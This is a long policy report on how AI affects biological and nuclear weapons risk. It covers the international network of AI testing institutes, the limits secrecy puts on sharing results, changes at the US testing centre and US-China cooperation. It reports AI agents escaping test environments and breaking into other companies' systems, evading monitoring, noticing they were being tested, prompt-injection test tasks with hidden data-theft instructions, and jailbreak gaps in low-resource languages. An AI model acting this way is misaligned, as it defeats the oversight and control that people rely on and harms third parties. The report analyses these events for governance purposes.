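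Experts have started to examine nuclear and biological risks together. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 specialists in California in April. The paper starts with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Because laboratories and power plants also run on software, such hacking skills may matter more for nuclear security than a model's knowledge of physics, though no public experiment has measured this.

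### How strong is the sceptics' case?

Sceptics can point out that the best laboratory evidence shows no significant gain from AI, while the most alarming results come from written tests. Hong and colleagues, citing Ho and Berg, say such tests leave out hands-on skill. Companies design and grade many of their own tests. None of the disclosed cases involved a finished weapon. Participants in Hong's study mostly failed even with a laboratory provided, and a real attack would also require materials, money and secrecy.

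The trial gives little support to the argument that small gains could multiply. If AI made success on each of three tasks 1.4 times as likely, and the successes were independent, success on all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). Using a model, the researchers estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. People who succeed at one task are probably more likely to succeed at the next anyway, so the gains overlap.

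A better reply is that AI now does more than answer questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that AI agents could choose a specialised biological tool, operate it and explain the results to someone who could not have used it alone. This would matter even if the models made no scientific discoveries, because it would make existing tools easier to use. The Forum is an industry body that helped to fund Hong's trial, and it presents this as something that "may" happen. If it does, the lack of safeguards on specialised tools becomes more serious, because the tools would no longer be difficult for non-specialists to use.

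Safeguards on the leading models may also fail to stop their abilities from spreading to other models. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even when those answers contain little biology. The new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. The company says it has caught several Chinese developers training models on Claude's answers without permission.

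The sceptics are probably right about novices using the models of 2025. Their case is much weaker for trained biologists using the models of late 2026, because nobody has published an experiment that tests it. Until then, stronger safeguards are a sensible precaution given the harm a mistake could cause, but they are not evidence that AI has already made an attack likely. A proper test would take a laboratory, many weeks and participants whose time is expensive. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models had already replaced the ones its participants used.

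## What the institutes' international network has done, and how secrecy limits it

A laboratory trial like Hong's takes months and a lot of money, so governments that worry about AI and weapons have good reason to divide such work and share the results. The Network, which already includes nine governments and the European Union, could organise this. Since 2024 its members have published three joint testing exercises and a common guide to testing, but none of these examines whether AI helps people make CBRN weapons. Most of this work was meant to settle basic methods, which may explain the gap. But secrecy would make a joint CBRN test difficult even if the methods were settled.

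### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began at the summit that followed Bletchley. Ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), dated 21 May. They said they might share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and exchange or jointly write tests "where appropriate", so each government could decide what to share.

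The network's membership changed before its first meeting. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members, but that in September 2024 the US secretaries of state and commerce named Kenya as the last of the initial ten. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany's lack of an institute cannot fully explain its absence, because Kenya and Australia had none at the time either. Germany decided to create one only in June 2026. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the government had still not settled many questions about the institute's powers by September.

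The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists three topics: AI-made content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-made content, such as fake images used for fraud or sexual abuse. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be, among other things, transparent and reproducible, which is hard to achieve when the tests are secret.

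In the same fact sheet, NIST announced the TRAINS taskforce, whose members are all American agencies. So from the first day, the United States kept its CBRN testing in a national body and worked with its partners on other subjects.

### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, in one of the three tests |
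| Reported June 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards on privacy, crime and intellectual property, and resistance to attempts to bypass them | 10 |
| Reported July 2025 | Two models as agents on leaks and fraud; two open models on hacking | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity | 9, for leaks and fraud |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in 2024. They chose easy public tests to find out whether three governments would get the same score for the same model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's first result on the mathematics test was 89.9%, against 96.4% for the Americans. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to limits on the length of answers and to the way their software read them. Singapore's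 corrected score was 96.2%. Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. The American team got the highest score, and had spent extra time improving its instructions to the model.

Singapore led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, and native speakers checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and both models were weakest against attempts to bypass their safeguards. The participants also had a third model grade the answers. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, often because it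 accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

The last exercise tested agents on fraud and leaks, with 156 tasks per language (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the request was innocent but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data. The two models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These rates are well below those of the previous exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

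Britain led the cybersecurity half, where participants changed one setting at a time to see what affected the scores. Most changes made no significant difference. Removing a tool had little effect, as did doubling the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop. The choice of test affected the scores most. These results are more encouraging than the pilot's, because they suggest that some differences between institutes' methods are harmless, at least for the two models tested.

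The United States is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, although the cybersecurity team used an American version of one test. Its absence matters because the American institute has access to unreleased models.

All three exercises avoided the usual obstacles to sharing by relying almost entirely on public test questions, and on models that anyone could download or were old enough to pose little commercial difficulty. Even so, Vij and Seah and their colleagues published the scores under labels such as "Model A" instead of the models' names.

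### A new name and a first guide

The Network changed its name in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, says that a meeting in San Diego the week before confirmed the new name. Some documents from earlier in 2025 carry the new name because their publishers have since updated them.

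The new name removed a word that the Trump administration disliked, which seems to have helped keep the United States in the group. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting and continued to take part. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that the institute was participating to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This differs from the Network's original mission statement, which included sharing AI's benefits among "countries at all stages of development".

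The members agreed on some principles that month, such as stating the purpose of each test and reporting how uncertain its results are. They did not agree on what information evaluators should share. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question and notes that it is hardest for tests of worrying abilities.

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, beside a large machine-learning conference, and published its first guide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. Much of the advice would have prevented the confusion of the pilot:

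- Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they choose a test.
- They should use one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, to adjust their instructions and settings, and keep the rest unseen for the final score.
- They should record the model's version, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on.
- They should check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgment, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated.

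The guidance does not discuss CBRN threats. Its closest example is a test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. An evaluator could apply most of it to multiple-choice questions about biology, but Hong's trial found that those questions poorly predict what people can do in a laboratory. The Network left out the parts of testing that matter most for weapons: human uplift studies, expert assessment, attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute promises more guides, with agents as the next priority.

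### Why results about weapons are hard to share

If the British institute tested an unreleased American model and found that the model could correct a mistake that usually stops beginners from making a biological weapon, every other member of the Network would want to know. Four independent obstacles would make it hard to share that finding.

The questions institutes use to test AI models can themselves be sensitive. To write good ones, an institute needs to know which steps in making a weapon most people get wrong, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Even without the answers, a list of questions could show a hostile reader which steps officials think are hardest.

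The finding itself is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. An attacker could learn from it which model to use and for what. If the institute had to get around safeguards first, its report would also contain a method for doing so. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the industry ministry's website, compares publishing such results in full to handing the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". A finding can be dangerous even if the researchers used only published science, so declassifying the questions would not solve the problem.

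The company also expects discretion, having voluntarily given the institute access to a product that its competitors have not seen. It may be especially reluctant to let the results reach the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the Network but can also penalise the company under the AI Act. Wählisch notes that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to its models. The company can still advertise that a government tested its model, without revealing what the government found.

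Finally, the institute would have to consider who may receive the result. Each country issues its own security clearances, and a government usually needs permission to pass on another's secrets. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and a 1958 treaty allows Britain and the United States to share information about nuclear weapons. The other members have narrower arrangements. A government can share a secret with all ten members only if it trusts every one of them.

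The move toward security therefore made it easier for the institutes to agree but harder for them to share information. Tests for bias are more contentious, but the institutes can share them more easily because hardly anyone would object to publishing the questions.

### Who learns what

No government has published a list of what it shares with whom, but the published work gives a fair idea of who receives which results.

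| Who receives the results | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The whole Network, and usually the public | Testing methods, scores on public tests, joint guidance |
| Britain and the United States | Results of joint tests on unreleased models, such as those of 2024 |
| The developer | Detailed findings about its own model, including weaknesses in its safeguards |
| One government | Tests in classified settings, and the work of bodies such as TRAINS |

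Britain and the United States shared a good deal in 2024, since they planned and ran tests on the same unreleased models. But outsiders cannot tell whether Britain gave the Americans all of its unpublished biology results. The White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 also showed that the relationship has limits.

A developer may well learn more about a model's dangers than most allied governments do. This is sensible, because only the developer can fix the model before release. But it means Japan or Australia may depend on an American company's own account of a risk that the American or British government has already measured.

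### Ways around the problem

Canada's institute proposes that evaluators withhold dangerous questions and instead explain how they wrote and checked them, perhaps with a few invented examples. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. It includes the Network's members among those who could securely receive methods for bypassing safeguards. It is stricter about CBRN questions, which it would share only in limited cases, after vetting, with people who need them.

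Sharing methods is the easiest solution, and the Network already does it. But institutes that share only methods lose the ability to find mistakes. In the pilot, nobody knew that Singapore's first score was too low until three teams had compared code and read the model's answers together. If the questions had been secret, the institutes would have had two different scores and no way to tell which was wrong. An error of that size on a biology test could make a dangerous model look safe.

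Institutes could share even less, by telling their partners only whether a model had passed or failed. This would protect the questions almost completely, but it would hide how close the result was. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and whose likely score on similar questions ranges from 74% to 89%. If the limit were 80%, "fail" would sound much more certain than the evidence justifies. The partners would also need to agree on the limit, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define their danger thresholds differently. A bare verdict might still be useful if it prompted other governments to ask for a confidential briefing.

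A third approach is to test models on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Hong's trial did this with laboratory work, and any government with the money could repeat it without access to secrets. But someone has to judge how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and the people best placed to do so have secret knowledge. They can assure their partners that the match is good, but they cannot easily prove it. Artificial tasks have other problems too. In the agent exercise, models sometimes detected that they were in a simulation, and one mentioned this while carrying out a harmful request. Published tasks also tend to end up in the training data for later models, which makes those models' scores misleading.

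The members could also form a smaller group whose staff all have suitable clearances. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, suggests dividing the Network into tiers, with established institutes as core members. A cleared group could exchange the questions, the transcripts and the reasoning, keeping nearly everything that the other methods lose. But it would leave out most of the Network, perhaps including the members least able to do their own tests. South Korea's small institute, for example, would gain more from British findings than Britain would from South Korean ones. Members outside the group would have to take its warnings on trust, which is easier for close allies than for countries that suspect the Americans of protecting their own companies.

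For CBRN threats, the best of these options seems to be a small group of officials with security clearances, with shared methods and stand-in tasks for everyone else. This would largely formalize what Britain and the United States already do, and Canada and Australia would be the easiest to add. A company could still object to sharing its own secrets, because a security clearance covers only government secrets.

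### The countries outside

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul Statement. It has never belonged to the Network and now promotes its own international AI organisation. Secrecy is a weak reason for its absence, because China could read the Network's published work anyway, and Chinese experts could have helped check translations into Mandarin without learning anything sensitive. The political reasons are stronger, especially since the United States said it takes part to counter authoritarian influence.

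The Network's members can test many of the best Chinese models even though China is not a member, because Chinese companies release them for anyone to download. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without needing China's cooperation. But a test after release comes too late to change the copies that people already have. To be useful, a warning has to come before release, and the Network has no channel to Chinese developers at that stage. Admitting China would create one, but it would also make the existing members even more careful about what they told the group. A separate arrangement with China on a few narrow matters would avoid that problem.

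Most developing countries are also outside the Network. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members. India is not a member, although it has an institute and hosted the 2026 AI summit, where the Network planned to meet. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* notes that mainly developed countries set up the first institutes; few other countries could spare the specialists.

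Their absence weakens the testing. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the agent exercise and supplied Kiswahili speakers. In the earlier exercise, one model resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards in Kiswahili only about half the time, and the two models' safety scores in that language differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. Neither exercise included requests about weapons, so nobody has shown publicly that CBRN safeguards have the same gaps. If they do, an attacker anywhere could exploit the gaps with a translation program, and the institutes would need speakers of many more languages to find them. Many of those speakers would come from countries that have no agreement to exchange secrets with Britain or the United States, so they would be hard to bring into a cleared group.

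## 2026: the American centre moves closer to the White House

In February 2026 the United States and the other members of the Network agreed on how evaluators should report their results. Four months later, officials in Washington told the American institute to stop publishing its evaluations. By November the institute had lost two directors and changed its name, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

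### Two directors lost in four months

In April CAISI's new director lost the job within days of getting it. He was a former Anthropic researcher, according to press reports that Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, later cited in a letter to the Commerce Department. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic that year. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The quarrel may be why the director lost his job.

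His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Since then, the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly with him: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

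The centre has little money for its work. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress had capped its funding at the same amount for 2024, when the institute was new. Since then, the number of companies with testing agreements has risen from two to five, and the centre has taken on comparisons with Chinese models.

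### The June order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second review of frontier models and put other agencies in charge of it. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design the review. It gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consultative role and did not mention CAISI.

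The agencies first build a classified set of tests for hacking skills. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting others, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier draft, according to Gizmodo) before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. Hospitals, banks and utilities might then be able to repair their software before attackers have the same model.

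The order covered cyberattacks but not biological or chemical weapons. A model that was unusually good at virology could fall outside the review if its hacking skills were ordinary. Any federal testing for biological risk before release therefore still depended on CAISI's own agreements with companies and on the weapons specialists in TRAINS.

Both reviews are voluntary, and the order's terms rule out reading it as a licensing scheme. Some people wanted much stricter rules. In May, Reuters reporter Godoy described one group's proposal for CAISI to lead on compulsory requirements for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million from AI. Companies would have had to pass a review to qualify for government contracts.

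A developer may find it hard to decline even a voluntary review. The government is a large customer, and the Anthropic dispute showed that it will punish a company that refuses a request. The White House had no licensing power to enforce its September request to keep new models from the British institute.

### The end of published evaluations

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or with developing biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

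Some findings are information hazards and should stay secret, but an evaluator can leave those out and publish the rest, as UK AISI did in 2024. Stopping all reports also hides findings that would not help anyone build a weapon.

Republicans objected as well as Democrats. On 26 June Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers build on the work (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also valued CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek, which had warned businesses about security flaws in the company's models. He accepted that CAISI needed the NSA's expertise and wanted the two to work together.

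At least one result became public after the pause. In his letter of 13 August, Khanna complained that evaluations were no longer appearing, but he also quoted a July evaluation of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI. The evaluation found that the Chinese model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. This result might have been an exception because the model was foreign or because CAISI had a British partner.

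### A summer of incidents without attackers

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left their test environments during cybersecurity exercises and broken into other companies' systems. The British institute had a similar incident that month. Meta disclosed one in August, and by September Anthropic had reported four cases. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 also escaped a testing environment in August.

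Members of Congress reacted quickly. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and 22 wrote to Anthropic, and that they called for hearings. They asked OpenAI how it monitors its agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its controls. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition accuses companies of not being fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

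Loss of control had been missing from the American mandate since June 2025. The "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick named then are easiest to picture as deliberate misuse. Evaluators test for misuse by trying to get as much dangerous help from a model as they can. They test for loss of control by giving the model an ordinary task and watching for actions that nobody requested. A model's score on the first kind of test is weak evidence of how it will behave on the second, because a model that is very good at hacking may still do only what it is told.

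The June order has the same gap. Its classified tests measure how well a model can hack, and its section on crime directs the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. But in the summer's incidents, nobody had told the agents to attack those companies, so a policy aimed at criminals and foreign spies did not fit the incidents well.

Lutnick's wording left CAISI free to study loss of control, because the risks he named were only examples. After July it was also hard to deny that loss of control was a demonstrable risk. CAISI may have been testing for it privately all along, but its mandate, unlike the British one, did not require it to.

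### The accord and its four layers

Trump responded on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The same day, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord expects of companies with frontier models:

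- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
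- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The three threats are the ones Lutnick listed in 2025. The clause about unintended access is new and is the clearest sign that the summer's incidents changed policy. But the accord leaves companies to deal with unintended access themselves, and the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. CAISSI could usefully check the auditors' work, but none of the four layers requires a company to give it access.

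The accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that laws may eventually follow. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Associated Press reported that, by early November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

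### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with AI's security risks while keeping the United States competitive. It is also meant to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

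*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the June review, is not part of the project. The omission is odd for a body concerned with infrastructure, CISA's speciality. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force is supposed to put the accord into practice and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards. Writing such standards is also one of CAISSI's main jobs.

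| Arrangement | Who runs it | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Models acting on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's testing agreements | Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | Covered | Covered | Not named in the 2025 mandate |
| June order | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| September accord | The companies | Covered | Covered | Covered where models enter systems in unintended ways |
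| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton | Through the accord | Through the accord | Through the accord |

These arrangements therefore cover biological weapons less well than hacking. If a company decides not to cooperate with CAISI, the government can still examine the model's hacking skills through the June review, but it has no similar fallback for biological weapons.

### The senators' letter

On 12 October, The Information reported that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

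The next day, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, released a letter to Clayton and Kratsios. Khanna had complained to the Commerce Department in August, and the senators' choice of addressees suggests they no longer thought the department made the decisions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes them as writing that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The count includes escapes, evaded monitoring and "other unexpected actions", so many may have been trivial.

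The coalition asked the administration to give CAISI enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models. It also wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and the department's national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, alongside qualified private testers. The laboratories are a sensible choice for testing weapons risks because they have the knowledge and the security clearances. Access is the harder problem for loss of control, since many of the summer's incidents happened inside companies, before outside testers would normally see a model. The compulsory audits the coalition demanded would do more to solve that problem than a bigger budget.

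### More influence or less independence

By November, CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

Supporters think the change could bring the centre prominence and money. They have a point about prominence. In June other agencies got the leading role in a review of frontier models, even though CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. An office that reports to the people who write the orders for such reviews is less likely to be overlooked. Testers who discover a week before a model's release that it gives real help with a pathogen also need someone who can telephone the company's chief executive and be taken seriously.

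Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The White House wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so it has a reason to dislike bad news about their models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such posts.

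The centre was never very independent, since Lutnick is a political appointee too. Ministers also control Britain's institute, but it still publishes its findings, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers and companies claim. Outsiders cannot check CAISI's tests of American models in this way.

So far the critics have the better evidence. The centre has already become less open, and Cairncross, who helped order that change, is one of the two officials due to supervise its senior staff. The extra money was still only a hope in November. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if an office that publishes nothing did so.

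### What foreign partners lose

Britain probably loses least. It was still testing models jointly with the Americans in July, and it can run its own tests when companies give it access. But the September request showed how quickly that access can stop, and when it does, British officials have no public American report to use instead.

Japan, Australia and the other members of the Network depend more on published work. For an unreleased American model, they can read the developer's safety report or whatever the British and American institutes choose to publish. The American institute's publications mattered particularly for biology, because it alone published its biology scores from the joint tests of 2024. Those scores gave other governments official results to compare with the company's.

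Partners also lose a way to find mistakes like Singapore's low mathematics score in the Network's first exercise, because an institute in Seoul or Ottawa that gets a surprising result on a new model can no longer compare it with the American figure. The Americans lose outside review of their own work, since nobody abroad can point out errors in a report they have not seen.

There is also a diplomatic drawback. In August a group of senators urged the administration to adopt a clear public framework for frontier models, partly to give allies confidence that the United States was "the safest and most reliable source" of advanced AI. In the letter, released by Senator Warner's office (2026), they present openness as an advantage in selling American technology. Openness also matters for security, because if Washington tells its allies that a Chinese model is dangerous, or that an American one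 is safe, they will want to see the tests. Close allies may get a confidential briefing, but most other governments would have to trust the judgment of a country that also wants to sell them a competing product.

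## Whether rival states share an interest in preventing CBRN attacks

The United States and China will not give each other confidential briefings about a dangerous model. Governments that distrust each other this much will cooperate against AI-assisted attacks only if each expects to gain. Many writers on AI policy think both countries would gain, at least from cooperating against terrorists.

### The case for cooperation

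The simplest argument for a shared interest is that no government would gain from a terrorist pandemic. An infectious disease crosses borders, so even a country the attackers meant to spare would soon have cases. In Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible where formal regulation is hard to achieve. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

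The claim is weaker for weapons whose effects stay local. A nerve agent harms people near where it is released. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, warns of attacks on crops or livestock that could devastate local or regional food supplies. A government that already arms militants against a neighbour might not mind such an attack very much. A terrorist nuclear explosion would also be local, but any state with nuclear material could face blame and retaliation.

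Governments have also already accepted the basic rule in the weapons treaties and in Resolution 1540, so negotiators would not need to argue about whether a terrorist group should have a biological weapon. But governments do not always obey the treaties they sign. The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's sponsors and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Supporters also like that the subject is narrow. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) proposes a working group of technical and policy experts, which could start without a treaty and later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. Castro's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) points out that cooperation would not require common laws either. It suggests joint research, incident reports and adversarial testing, and compares them to American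 and Soviet work on nuclear safety.

Cooperation on CBRN threats also avoids most disputes over speech and values. Washington and Beijing will not agree on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan, but they can both tell companies to refuse requests for help with a pathogen without settling that. Disputes return when companies must decide which biologists to trust. An American company that limits help with advanced biology to vetted users has to decide whether a Chinese state laboratory can qualify, and Beijing will care about the decision.

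### An invented example

A shared interest does not guarantee cooperation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two states each expect to lose an average of 2 units a year to terrorists who use AI. Each can impose safeguards on its companies' models at a cost of 0.3 units a year. Safeguards halve each state's expected loss to 1, but only if both states adopt them, because attackers will otherwise use the less protected system.

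| | B adopts safeguards | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts safeguards** | A loses 1.3, B loses 1.3 | A loses 2.3, B loses 2 |
| **A does nothing** | A loses 2, B loses 2.3 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

If A expects B to adopt safeguards, A should adopt them too, since 1.3 is less than 2. If A expects B to do nothing, A should also do nothing, since 2 is less than 2.3. The same goes for B. Both states would prefer that both adopt safeguards, but they can remain stuck with neither doing so. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

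A state that dropped its safeguards against CBRN attacks while its rival kept them would raise its own yearly loss from 1.3 to 2. Once each state trusts the other to have safeguards, neither has a reason to drop its own. In an arms race, by contrast, a state can gain by cheating while its rival keeps its word.

That trust can be fairly weak. If *p* is the probability that B will adopt safeguards, A can expect to lose 2.3 − *p* by adopting them and 2 by doing nothing, so adopting is better whenever *p* is above 30%.

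But B may want proof that A is complying, and that proof may reveal A's secrets. Suppose each state loses 0.4 by revealing secrets to prove compliance. If both cooperate, each now loses 1.7, which is still better than losing 2. However, if A must reveal its secrets before it knows what B will do, A needs to be more than 70% sure that B will cooperate. If the loss from revealing secrets is more than 0.7, cooperation fails, because even if the states fully trusted each other, cooperating would leave both worse off than doing nothing.

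Other assumptions would change the result. If attackers were slow to switch systems, so that one state's safeguards cut its own expected loss to 1.6, adopting them alone would bring its total loss to 1.9, and neither state would need an agreement. American companies did strengthen their biological safeguards in 2025 without waiting for Chinese companies, though they also had their reputations to protect. A capable, unprotected open-weight model from a third country would reduce the benefit of safeguards for both states and could eliminate it.

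### The price of proof

Political scientists have studied the same problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. In their model, one state can arm in secret while another offers it concessions not to. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only when

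δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* is what the cheating state would gain from a new weapon, compared with its position if the other state caught and punished it. An attempt to build the weapon costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. The factor δ discounts future gains and losses. The left-hand side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

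Inspections make cheating easier to detect and therefore less attractive. But inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, and the inspected state may then fear an attack more than it values the deal. Coe and Vaynman find this dilemma in three periods of arming that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, states had most success in limiting large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage, without inspections.

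In 1963, disagreement over the number of inspections was one of the main obstacles to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet Union offered three a year while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

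The inequality also helps explain why safeguards against terrorists should be easier to agree on than limits on states' own weapons. A state gains nothing when terrorists can misuse its companies' models, so *G* is about zero and the right side is negative. The deal can then last with very little monitoring. A state that wants its own biological weapon may have a large *G*, and its rivals would need far more proof that it was complying.

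### What rivals can safely share

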